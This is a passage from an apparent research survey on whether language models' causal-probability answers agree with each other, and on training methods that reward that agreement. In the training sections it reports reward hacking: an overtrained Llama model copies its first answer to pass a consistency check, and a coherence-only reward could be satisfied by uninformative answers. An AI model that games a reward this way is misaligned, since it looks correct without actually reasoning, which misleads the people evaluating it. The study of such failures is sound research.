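| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.41 |
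| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.50 |

GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual for different reasons. GLM's mismatches mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging several replies would remove much of the error. Gemini's vary just as much, but often around a nonzero value. DeepSeek's answers fit together almost exactly on most items but are consistently off on a few.

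Haiku's direct answers tend to be higher than its other answers imply, and Gemini's tend to be lower. But in both models most of the disagreement varies from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove the persistent part.

Longer reasoning was not associated with more agreement between a model's answers. The two most coherent models wrote about 400 and 500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek wrote 16,900. This comparison is weak evidence, since different companies' models differ in many other ways. But Potash also compared wordings of the same question within each model, and the wording that drew out more reasoning did not raise or lower agreement.

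The largest failures came from claims that are true only if several linked statements are all true. When the prompt described the evidence for these claims in words, the mean residual was 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. The models had trouble averaging over a hidden variable, a problem of ordinary probability that would arise even without causal questions. Vague language can't be the main cause, because the same two models had residuals of only 0.11 and 0.08 on equally vague descriptions of a faulty pump.

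### The back-door items

Only the five causal items compare answers on different rungs. One describes 500 batteries that technicians charged either slowly or fast. Of the slow-charged batteries, 59.8% kept most of their capacity, partly because technicians used slow charging mainly on batteries from a newer production line. The back-door formula corrects for this bias and estimates that 52.6% would keep most of their capacity if all 500 were charged slowly. The model must give this interventional answer in one call. In other calls, it must give the share of batteries from each line and the success rates within each line.

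Each item has two such comparisons, one for each way of charging, which makes 70 across the seven models. The residual was at most 0.01 in 68 of them. The two failures, one by DeepSeek and one by GLM, were on the same item. DeepSeek's answer for the share of batteries that would keep their capacity if all were charged slowly was 67.35%, which is exactly the rate among the batteries that technicians did charge slowly. Its other answers imply 60.5%. GLM also gave the observed rate for fast charging, 37.5%, while its other answers imply 27.5%.

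*RAudit* (2026) calls this mistake "rung collapse", meaning that a causal question is answered with evidence sufficient only for a lower rung. As the previous section explained, a model that always substitutes correlations for effects can pass all checks that use only its observational and interventional answers. Potash could catch the mistake here because the prompt specifies that the production line is the only other factor, which rules out the causal models that would have made the answers coherent.

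The performance is good, but the test is small. A model that gets one item in four wrong would still answer all five correctly about 24% of the time. The prompts supply every count, so a model can calculate each answer from the table. Passing shows that it can tell the two kinds of question apart and do the arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that a model's answers would be coherent when its beliefs about a real medicine come from thousands of documents. None of the items is a counterfactual question.

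### Why disagreement goes with error

Within each model that Potash tested, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. An examiner can calculate a residual without knowing the right answer, so large residuals could be used to flag possible errors in answers that nobody can check.

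Part of the correlation is arithmetic, as Potash points out. Let a be the error of the direct answer in log-odds and b the error of the figure that the model's other answers imply. The truth cancels when we subtract the second figure from the first, so the residual is a − b. A large residual therefore guarantees that at least one of the errors is large. If the residual is 1, for example, a or b must be at least 0.5 in size.

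This would produce a correlation even if the residual carried no other information. If a and b were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the rank correlation between the size of the residual and the size of a would be about 0.37, not far below the lowest of the seven. That figure is only a rough guide, because a model's two errors are often in the same direction, which weakens the arithmetic link, and hard questions can make both errors larger, which strengthens the correlation.

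The residual doesn't show which answer is wrong. Among Gemini's comparisons with a residual above 0.5, the figure implied by its other answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time, compared with only 28% for Haiku. Always replacing the direct answer with the implied one would therefore improve many of Gemini's worst answers but make many of Haiku's less accurate.

A small residual doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because a and b can be large and equal. GPT-6.1 Sol's mean residual was 0.08, but its mean error was 0.34, or about 8 percentage points for probabilities near one half. Some of that error comes from items with words such as "usually", where the study treats the hidden number behind the word as the truth. A model that reads "usually" as 70% when the hidden number is 85% can be wrong but perfectly coherent.

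### Impossible answers about necessity

Counterfactual questions need a different comparison, because even perfect records and a perfect trial usually narrow the probability of necessity (PN) only to a range. In June 2026, *WorldKernel* reported a test on 300 randomly generated populations with a two-valued treatment and outcome. A language model was given the observational and interventional data for each population and asked for PN. In 28% of cases, no population with those data could have the PN it gave.

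The paper also calculated PN by assuming that the two potential outcomes are independent, the shortcut that passed every check in the previous section. Independence always describes some possible population, so all of these answers were possible. They were still off by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.23 for the language model.

The language model may have done only slightly better than a rule that ignores the data and always answers 0.5. Suppose the 300 populations came from a distribution that makes every mix of the four response types about equally likely. The independence rule would then be off by about 0.17 on average, close to the reported figure. Always answering 0.5 would be off by about 0.25 and would give an impossible answer about a third of the time.

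We can't easily tell how far the result generalises. The paper describes the system only as "a frontier language model" and doesn't report how many times it answered each question. Without repeated answers, we can't distinguish impossible answers that occurred by chance in one reply from those the model would give every time. The paper treats the language model as a secondary probe and acknowledges that it tested only one.

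*WorldKernel* names Claude, without a version, only in the experiment described in the first section, where Claude gave a PN of 0.40 on all five calls. The paper attributes this answer to an assumption of independence, but that assumption would have produced 0.50. A simpler explanation may be that Claude calculated a different quantity and reported it as PN. The outcome rates are 0.7 with the treatment and 0.5 without it, so 0.40 is both the relative increase in the rate, 0.7/0.5 − 1, and the lower limit on PS, (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5. Because 0.40 also lies within the limits on PN, 0.286 to 0.714, the coherence check would not have detected this mistake.

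In another single case, the treatment acts partly through an intermediate variable, and the question was how much of its effect is direct. The data are consistent with any value from −0.381 to 0.187, so the direct effect could be harmful or helpful. The language model answered −0.09 on every call. The paper concludes that prediction "cannot represent" this kind of uncertainty, but single-number replies from one system are limited evidence for such a broad claim. An examiner could test the claim by asking the model for the lowest and highest values consistent with the data.

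These tests compare the language model's answers with figures in the prompt. If the model misread a table, its PN might still be consistent with the misread figures. Asking the model for the recovery rates in separate calls would show whether its PN contradicts its own answers or only the prompt.

### Agreement with itself and agreement with the truth

Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025) measure both coherence and accuracy in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*. They call a model's reasoning externally valid if its estimates match the true values, and internally consistent if it gives equal values to quantities that must be equal. Both comparisons allow a margin of error. They sort models into four types by whether their reasoning is valid and whether it is consistent.

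Their test uses the rule that the PNS for a chain of causes is the product of the PNS values for its links. Suppose the medicine works only by lowering fever. If it lowers the fever of 40% of patients, and a lower temperature makes the difference between recovery and illness for 50%, then the medicine helps 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% of patients. The rule requires that neither step ever works in reverse and that no hidden factor affects both.

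Maasch and colleagues test agreement with a puzzle about a party. Each guest is happy if she receives enough candies or if certain other guests are happy, so happiness spreads from Xinyu, through several others, to Yasmin. They vary how the candies are handed out and ask the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether Celine is happy, and whether she would be if Xinyu were happy regardless of the candies. They calculate the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) from the replies, rather than asking the model for one, then check whether the PNS for the whole chain from Xinyu to Yasmin equals the product of the values for its parts.

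Maasch and colleagues obtained 1,000 estimates of each quantity from each of seven models. A model passed on a quantity if at least 90% of its estimates were within 10% of the target. Only OpenAI's o1 was both valid and consistent. When shown worked examples, GPT-4o was usually right about the parts, and on average more than 95% of the products calculated from them were accurate, but none of its estimates for the whole chain was. They compare it to a student who passes a quiz by memorising and doesn't notice that two questions are the same problem.

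They classify GPT-4o as close to "valid but inconsistent". Exactly correct answers would always agree with each other, but an answer counts as valid if it falls within a margin of error. If the truth is 0.50, estimates of 0.46 and 0.54 are each within 10% of it but differ from each other by 17%. The opposite type, "invalid but consistent", includes a model whose estimate for the whole chain and product of estimates for the parts are both twice the true value. Those two figures agree, so only a comparison with the true value would expose the error.

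Maasch and colleagues present the test as a demonstration of their method. It covers one puzzle, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested. It compares one probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) with a product of others, so it doesn't check counterfactual answers against observational ones. In this puzzle, one guest's happiness never makes another unhappy, so PNS equals the average effect, and an examiner could calculate it from interventional answers alone.

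### "Inconsistency" scores that measure accuracy

The party puzzle grew out of an earlier study, *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024), in which González and Nori asked GPT-2, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 whether each number from 1 to 400 is divisible by 6, and whether it would be if it were divisible by 3. From the replies they calculated the probability that divisibility by 3 is necessary (PN) and sufficient (PS) for divisibility by 6. The true PN is 1 and the true PS is 0.50, and GPT-4's answers gave 0.984 and 0.505. Comparing a model's PN and PS with the true values measures its accuracy.

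Signs of incoherence appeared by accident, as negative probabilities. Of the 400 numbers, 66 (16.5%) are divisible by 6, and no number would be if it were not divisible by 3. If a model wrongly says that 20% of the numbers would be divisible by 6 under that supposition, the formula for PN gives (0.165 − 0.20)/0.165 = −0.21. Divisibility by 3 never prevents divisibility by 6, so no correct set of answers could produce this result. The model's counterfactual answers contradict its factual ones, and a reader can detect this without knowing the right answers.

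Later work replaced these estimates with a "necessity inconsistency rate" and a "sufficiency inconsistency rate". *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) defines the first as how often a model is wrong about whether the cause was necessary in an individual case. The names are misleading, because a model with a high rate may still give answers that are entirely consistent with each other.

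Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) used the same rates in *RE-IMAGINE* to test a wider range of models. They automatically rewrote 50 school mathematics problems so that each had a yes-or-no condition and a yes-or-no result, then asked about both the original and the changed condition. Again o1 did best, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller Llama models did worst. The framework's three levels are based on the ladder of causation, but they are ways of altering a problem, such as changing its numbers or adding a supposition that overrides part of it. A drop in score from one level to the next shows that the altered problems are harder, but doesn't show whether the answers contradict each other.

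Two tests from June 2026 cover observational, interventional and counterfactual questions in Pearl's sense, but they also score accuracy rather than agreement. *Caliper* (2026) supplies a right answer for each question and examines whether models rely on familiar words such as "smoking" and "cancer" instead of the causal structure. *Vernier* (2026) reports accuracy separately for each type of question, using 200 questions from CLadder, a widely used set of yes-or-no causal questions. Yes-or-no answers can conflict, for example if a model says that the medicine raises the recovery rate but helps nobody. However, most of the equations in earlier sections need numerical answers.

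Outside causal reasoning, *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) applies a check like Potash's to text classifiers. It tests whether a classifier's probabilities for broad and narrow labels are consistent, and whether inconsistencies tend to accompany wrong classifications.

A fuller test of the causal ladder, with nine questions about each of 100 invented populations in three wordings, would take 2,700 prompts. At the prices Potash paid, it would cost about $1 for Claude Haiku 5.5, $7 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $120 for Grok 4.7.

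## Selecting and training answers for agreement

Agreement between a model's answers can also help improve them. A developer can discard replies that contradict each other and ask again, or train the model by rewarding replies that agree. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) do both in *Better Think Thrice*, using a check they call double counterfactual consistency.

### Changing a condition and changing it back

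The check has three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It changes one condition in the question and answers again.
3. It undoes the change and answers a third time.

The first and third answers must match. In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions, of which a quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, calculated that 25 were OLED. It then introduced a hypothetical promotion that sold five more smart TVs within the same total, which left 20 OLED. Finally, it removed that change and got 25 again.

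The requirement follows from the consistency rule. If the condition T originally had the value t, setting T to something else and then back to t has the same result as setting it to t once, because the later setting replaces the earlier one. The third answer should therefore be Y_t, which equals the original Y because T was already t.

This assumes that the last step restores the original question, but the model has to write both changes itself. Qwen3 8B correctly worked out that a holidaymaker who uses an ounce of sunscreen an hour needs four 8-ounce bottles. It then supposed that she applied it every two hours, and got two bottles. To undo this, it went back to hourly use but also doubled the size of the bottles, so it got two again. All three answers were right for the questions the model had written, but the first and third didn't match.

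### Three uses of the check

Lin and colleagues tested six open models from three families: Llama (3.1 8B and 3.2 3B), Phi (Phi-4 and Phi-3.5 Mini) and Qwen3 (8B and 4B). They first used the check as a score, the share of questions on which the first and third answers match. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most models were accurate more often than they were consistent. The reverse was generally true on CruxEval, which asks about short computer programs, and both figures were low on the harder MATH problems. Lin and colleagues suggest that the GSM8K result arose because the models had memorised much of that set. The sunscreen example suggests another possible reason, that a model can solve a problem and still fail to write a proper reversal.

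The second use is to sample replies until the first and third answers agree, which took 3.97 attempts on average. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about one in four. The third use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded replies more likely. The models trained on batches of 64 test questions without the correct answers, but the prompts usually included a few worked examples made from labelled data.

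| Questions | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| GSM8K with an added condition | Rose substantially, and slightly more with training than with resampling |
| GSM8K with irrelevant information added | Rose in the same way, except for the Qwen models |
| CruxEval with a counterfactual change to the program | Rose for the Llama models, fell for others |
| Original GSM8K | Little or no gain over worked examples alone |
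| Original CruxEval | Rose for the Llama models and Phi-3.5 Mini |

The Qwen models did worse on the second set because the worked examples seemed to disrupt their usual reasoning. Without the examples, resampling raised their accuracy on both altered versions of GSM8K.

Some of the gain from resampling may be unrelated to counterfactuals. Suppose a model gives the right answer half the time and each of five wrong answers 10% of the time. If we ask it twice and keep only matching pairs, 83% of the pairs we keep will be right, because two wrong answers rarely match. But if it gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40%, only 31% will be right. Lin and colleagues compare their resampling method, which uses about twelve answers per question, with models that answer once. A majority vote among twelve ordinary answers would have been a fairer comparison.

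### Copying the first answer

The check does not directly limit the middle answer. Phi-4 could have said that the promotion left 30 OLED televisions instead of 20 and still passed. A model would also pass if it ignored both changes, or chose a change that made no difference, such as moving the sale to a Tuesday. The easiest way to pass is to copy the first answer into the third.

Lin and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Llama 3.2 3B for five passes through the data, one more than their usual setting. In the problem, Randolph is 55 and Sydney is 50. Randolph will reveal his age only if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney, and otherwise the answer is 0. The model wrongly answered 55. It then changed the rule so that Randolph might give a random number, and answered "cannot be determined". Finally, it restated the changed rule instead of undoing it, wrote that the rule called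 for a random number, and answered 55. The reply earned the reward because the first and third answers matched. This single example doesn't show how common copying was, or whether it had already begun in the fourth pass.

Their main remedy is to stop training early. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar collapse in a method where an evaluator model judges replies, usually without the right answers. It warns that early stopping can avoid the collapse but leaves the weakness in place. Early stopping there also depends on measuring accuracy, which requires at least a few right answers. In that study, supplying right answers for 1% of the prompts was enough to prevent the collapse.

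The other remedy is to ask the three questions in separate calls, each receiving only the answer from the step before. This takes more computing and complicates the training. A model can also still pass by repeating the answer it receives, which carries its first answer through to the third. The trainer could withhold the earlier answers and supply only the restored question, but this is the same as the original question, so a match would show only that the model gives stable answers.

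Other recent methods make copying harder. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026) scores pairs of replies, one to a spatial reasoning question and one to an altered version of it, then converts the score into a reward for each reply. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) takes its reference answers from separate calls to the original model before training begins. Because these answers stay fixed, training can't produce agreement by shifting both sides of the comparison, but any mistakes in them remain. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026) rewards a changed answer when the change in the question matters and an unchanged one when it doesn't. A model that ignores every change would fail, but this training requires a solver to work out which changes matter.

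### Why agreement can strengthen a mistake

Simpler rewards for agreement have had similar trouble. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied rewards that a model earns for giving the same answer as most of its other replies, or for being confident. They show that such training amplifies whatever the model already prefers. If the most common answer has probability p, completing the optimisation for one round of majority voting would raise it to

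p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β measures how strongly the training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, a wrong answer that the model gives 60% of the time would rise to 80%. A real training step goes only part of the way.

In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding confidence. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it became more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. When the reward was instead based on majority voting over a large set of problems, accuracy rose at first but later fell while the reward kept rising. Training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues found that a model trained on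 science questions collapsed to a single output after 500 steps.

Double counterfactual consistency is a harder test than majority voting if the model actually changes the question and then changes it back. A model that has learned to copy no longer makes these changes. Lin and colleagues' small batches may offer some protection, since He and colleagues find that training on small datasets avoids the collapse.

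### Rewarding the Tian–Pearl relations

The Tian–Pearl relations also constrain the middle answer. Suppose a model gives three answers: 60% of the 400 people who took the medicine recovered, 50% of those 400 would have recovered without it, and 60% recover once we restore the original condition. These answers pass Lin and colleagues' check. But the middle one implies that 200 takers would have recovered without the medicine. Adding the 300 non-takers who recovered gives 500 people, or 50%, which contradicts the model's answer that 42% of the 1,000 would recover if nobody took it.

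Yet a model rewarded only for coherence could satisfy every relation without learning anything about the medicine. It could answer 0.5 to each of the seven questions needed to rebuild the table of response types. Every cell would then be 0.125, so the answers would be coherent and earn full reward for any medicine.

The trainer can prevent this by checking the observational answers against records and the interventional answers against a trial. The model could then calculate the lower bounds on the probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS) and always answer with those.

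| | True answer | Always 0.5 | Lower limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(x) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| P(y\|x) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| P(y\|x') | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P(y_x) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| P(y_x') | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| PN | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PS | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| PNS | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

All three columns are coherent, so the reward gives the model no reason to move from either wrong column to the true one.

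One good argument for making answers agree is that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent set always reduces their total squared error. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends this known result. The proof works because the truth is coherent, and any mixture of coherent sets is also coherent.

We can apply this to the earlier example, in which a model wrongly gives 0.125 for PN and so puts the share of helped takers in the population at 0.03 instead of 0.16. With the records held fixed, that share and P(y_x') must sum to at least 0.54, but they sum to only 0.45. The shortest repair raises each by 0.045, to 0.075 and 0.465. This makes the previously correct P(y_x') wrong, but reduces the total squared error from 0.0169 to about 0.0093.

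The guarantee applies only to the shortest repair, and training may produce a different one. Dragonevskiy trained language models against an opponent that searches for sets of bets that would guarantee a loss for anyone betting at the model's probabilities. Contradictions between claims and their negations fell by a factor of about 100, but half the runs ended in uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded calibration fixed this without reducing accuracy. A larger model became almost perfectly coherent, but it was also almost totally confident on most questions, which Dragonevskiy regards partly as degeneration. The experiments covered only ordinary probabilities, not interventions or counterfactuals.

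### Training on correct answers

Hüyük and colleagues avoid these loopholes by comparing the model's answers with correct ones. In *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, they ask a model what happened in each case and what would have happened if the cause had been different. The necessity and sufficiency inconsistency rates from the previous section measure the share of all cases that the model misjudges. Two further rates cover cases in which only the cause or only the effect occurred.

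These rates count errors that cancel out in PN. Of the 240 people who took the medicine and recovered, 160 needed it to recover. Suppose a model predicts that 40 of those 160 would have recovered anyway, and that 40 of the other 80 needed the medicine. Its PN is still 160/240, but its predictions are wrong for 80 of the 1,000 people, so its necessity inconsistency rate is 8%.

Hüyük and colleagues compare three ways of training Phi-3 mini, a small language model:

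- Supervised training shows it correct answers to both the factual and the counterfactual questions.
- Preference training samples several replies to each question and teaches the model to prefer correct ones.
- Causal consistency feedback puts both questions in one dialogue and prefers the pair of answers that gets more of the necessity and sufficiency judgements right.

In a puzzle about guests and candies, training on only factual or only counterfactual questions reduced errors on those questions but didn't improve the sufficiency rate. Causal consistency feedback improved both kinds of answer and the sufficiency rate.

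They then tried three more realistic problems, on breast cancer treatment, faults in power lines and school mathematics. The table gives the average inconsistency rate relative to the untrained model, so 0.50 means half that model's rate and anything above 1 means training made the answers less consistent. The letters stand for a chain in which A affects B and B affects C.

| Training and test | Supervised | Preference | Causal consistency |
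|---|---|---|---|
| Same cause and effect | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Same cause, new effect | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.80 |
| New cause, same effect | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Trained on A→B and B→C, tested on A→C | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Trained on A→B and A→C, tested on B→C | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Trained on A→C and B→C, tested on A→B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The gains often carried over to new causal relationships, but not when the effect was new. In the breast cancer problem, training with causal consistency feedback on a different effect of the same cause raised the average error rate from 26% to 77%, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. Causal consistency feedback was the best of the three methods in only two of the six rows. Including correct counterfactual answers seems to have mattered more than pairing them, since training on factual answers alone lowered the rate only to about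 0.72 when the cause and effect stayed the same.

Hüyük and colleagues could calculate every correct answer because they had specified the rules of each problem. Nobody has the counterfactual answers for real patients, so a reward that doesn't need them is attractive. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalizing incoherence during training, which requires no correct answers, as a complement to other training signals. It also cites evidence that training forecasters on actual outcomes makes their forecasts more coherent, even when coherence isn't part of the reward.

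*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer is the same whether a model used sound causal reasoning or a correlation that happens to give the same result, as it does when there is no confounding.

As of December 2026, no published method appears to train a language model on the Tian–Pearl relations between observational, interventional and counterfactual answers. The closest work trains on causal questions with known answers. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) uses questions of all three kinds, with rewards that a program can verify. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) includes questions about the probability of sufficiency, and omits necessary figures from some problems to test whether the model can detect that the answer can't be calculated.
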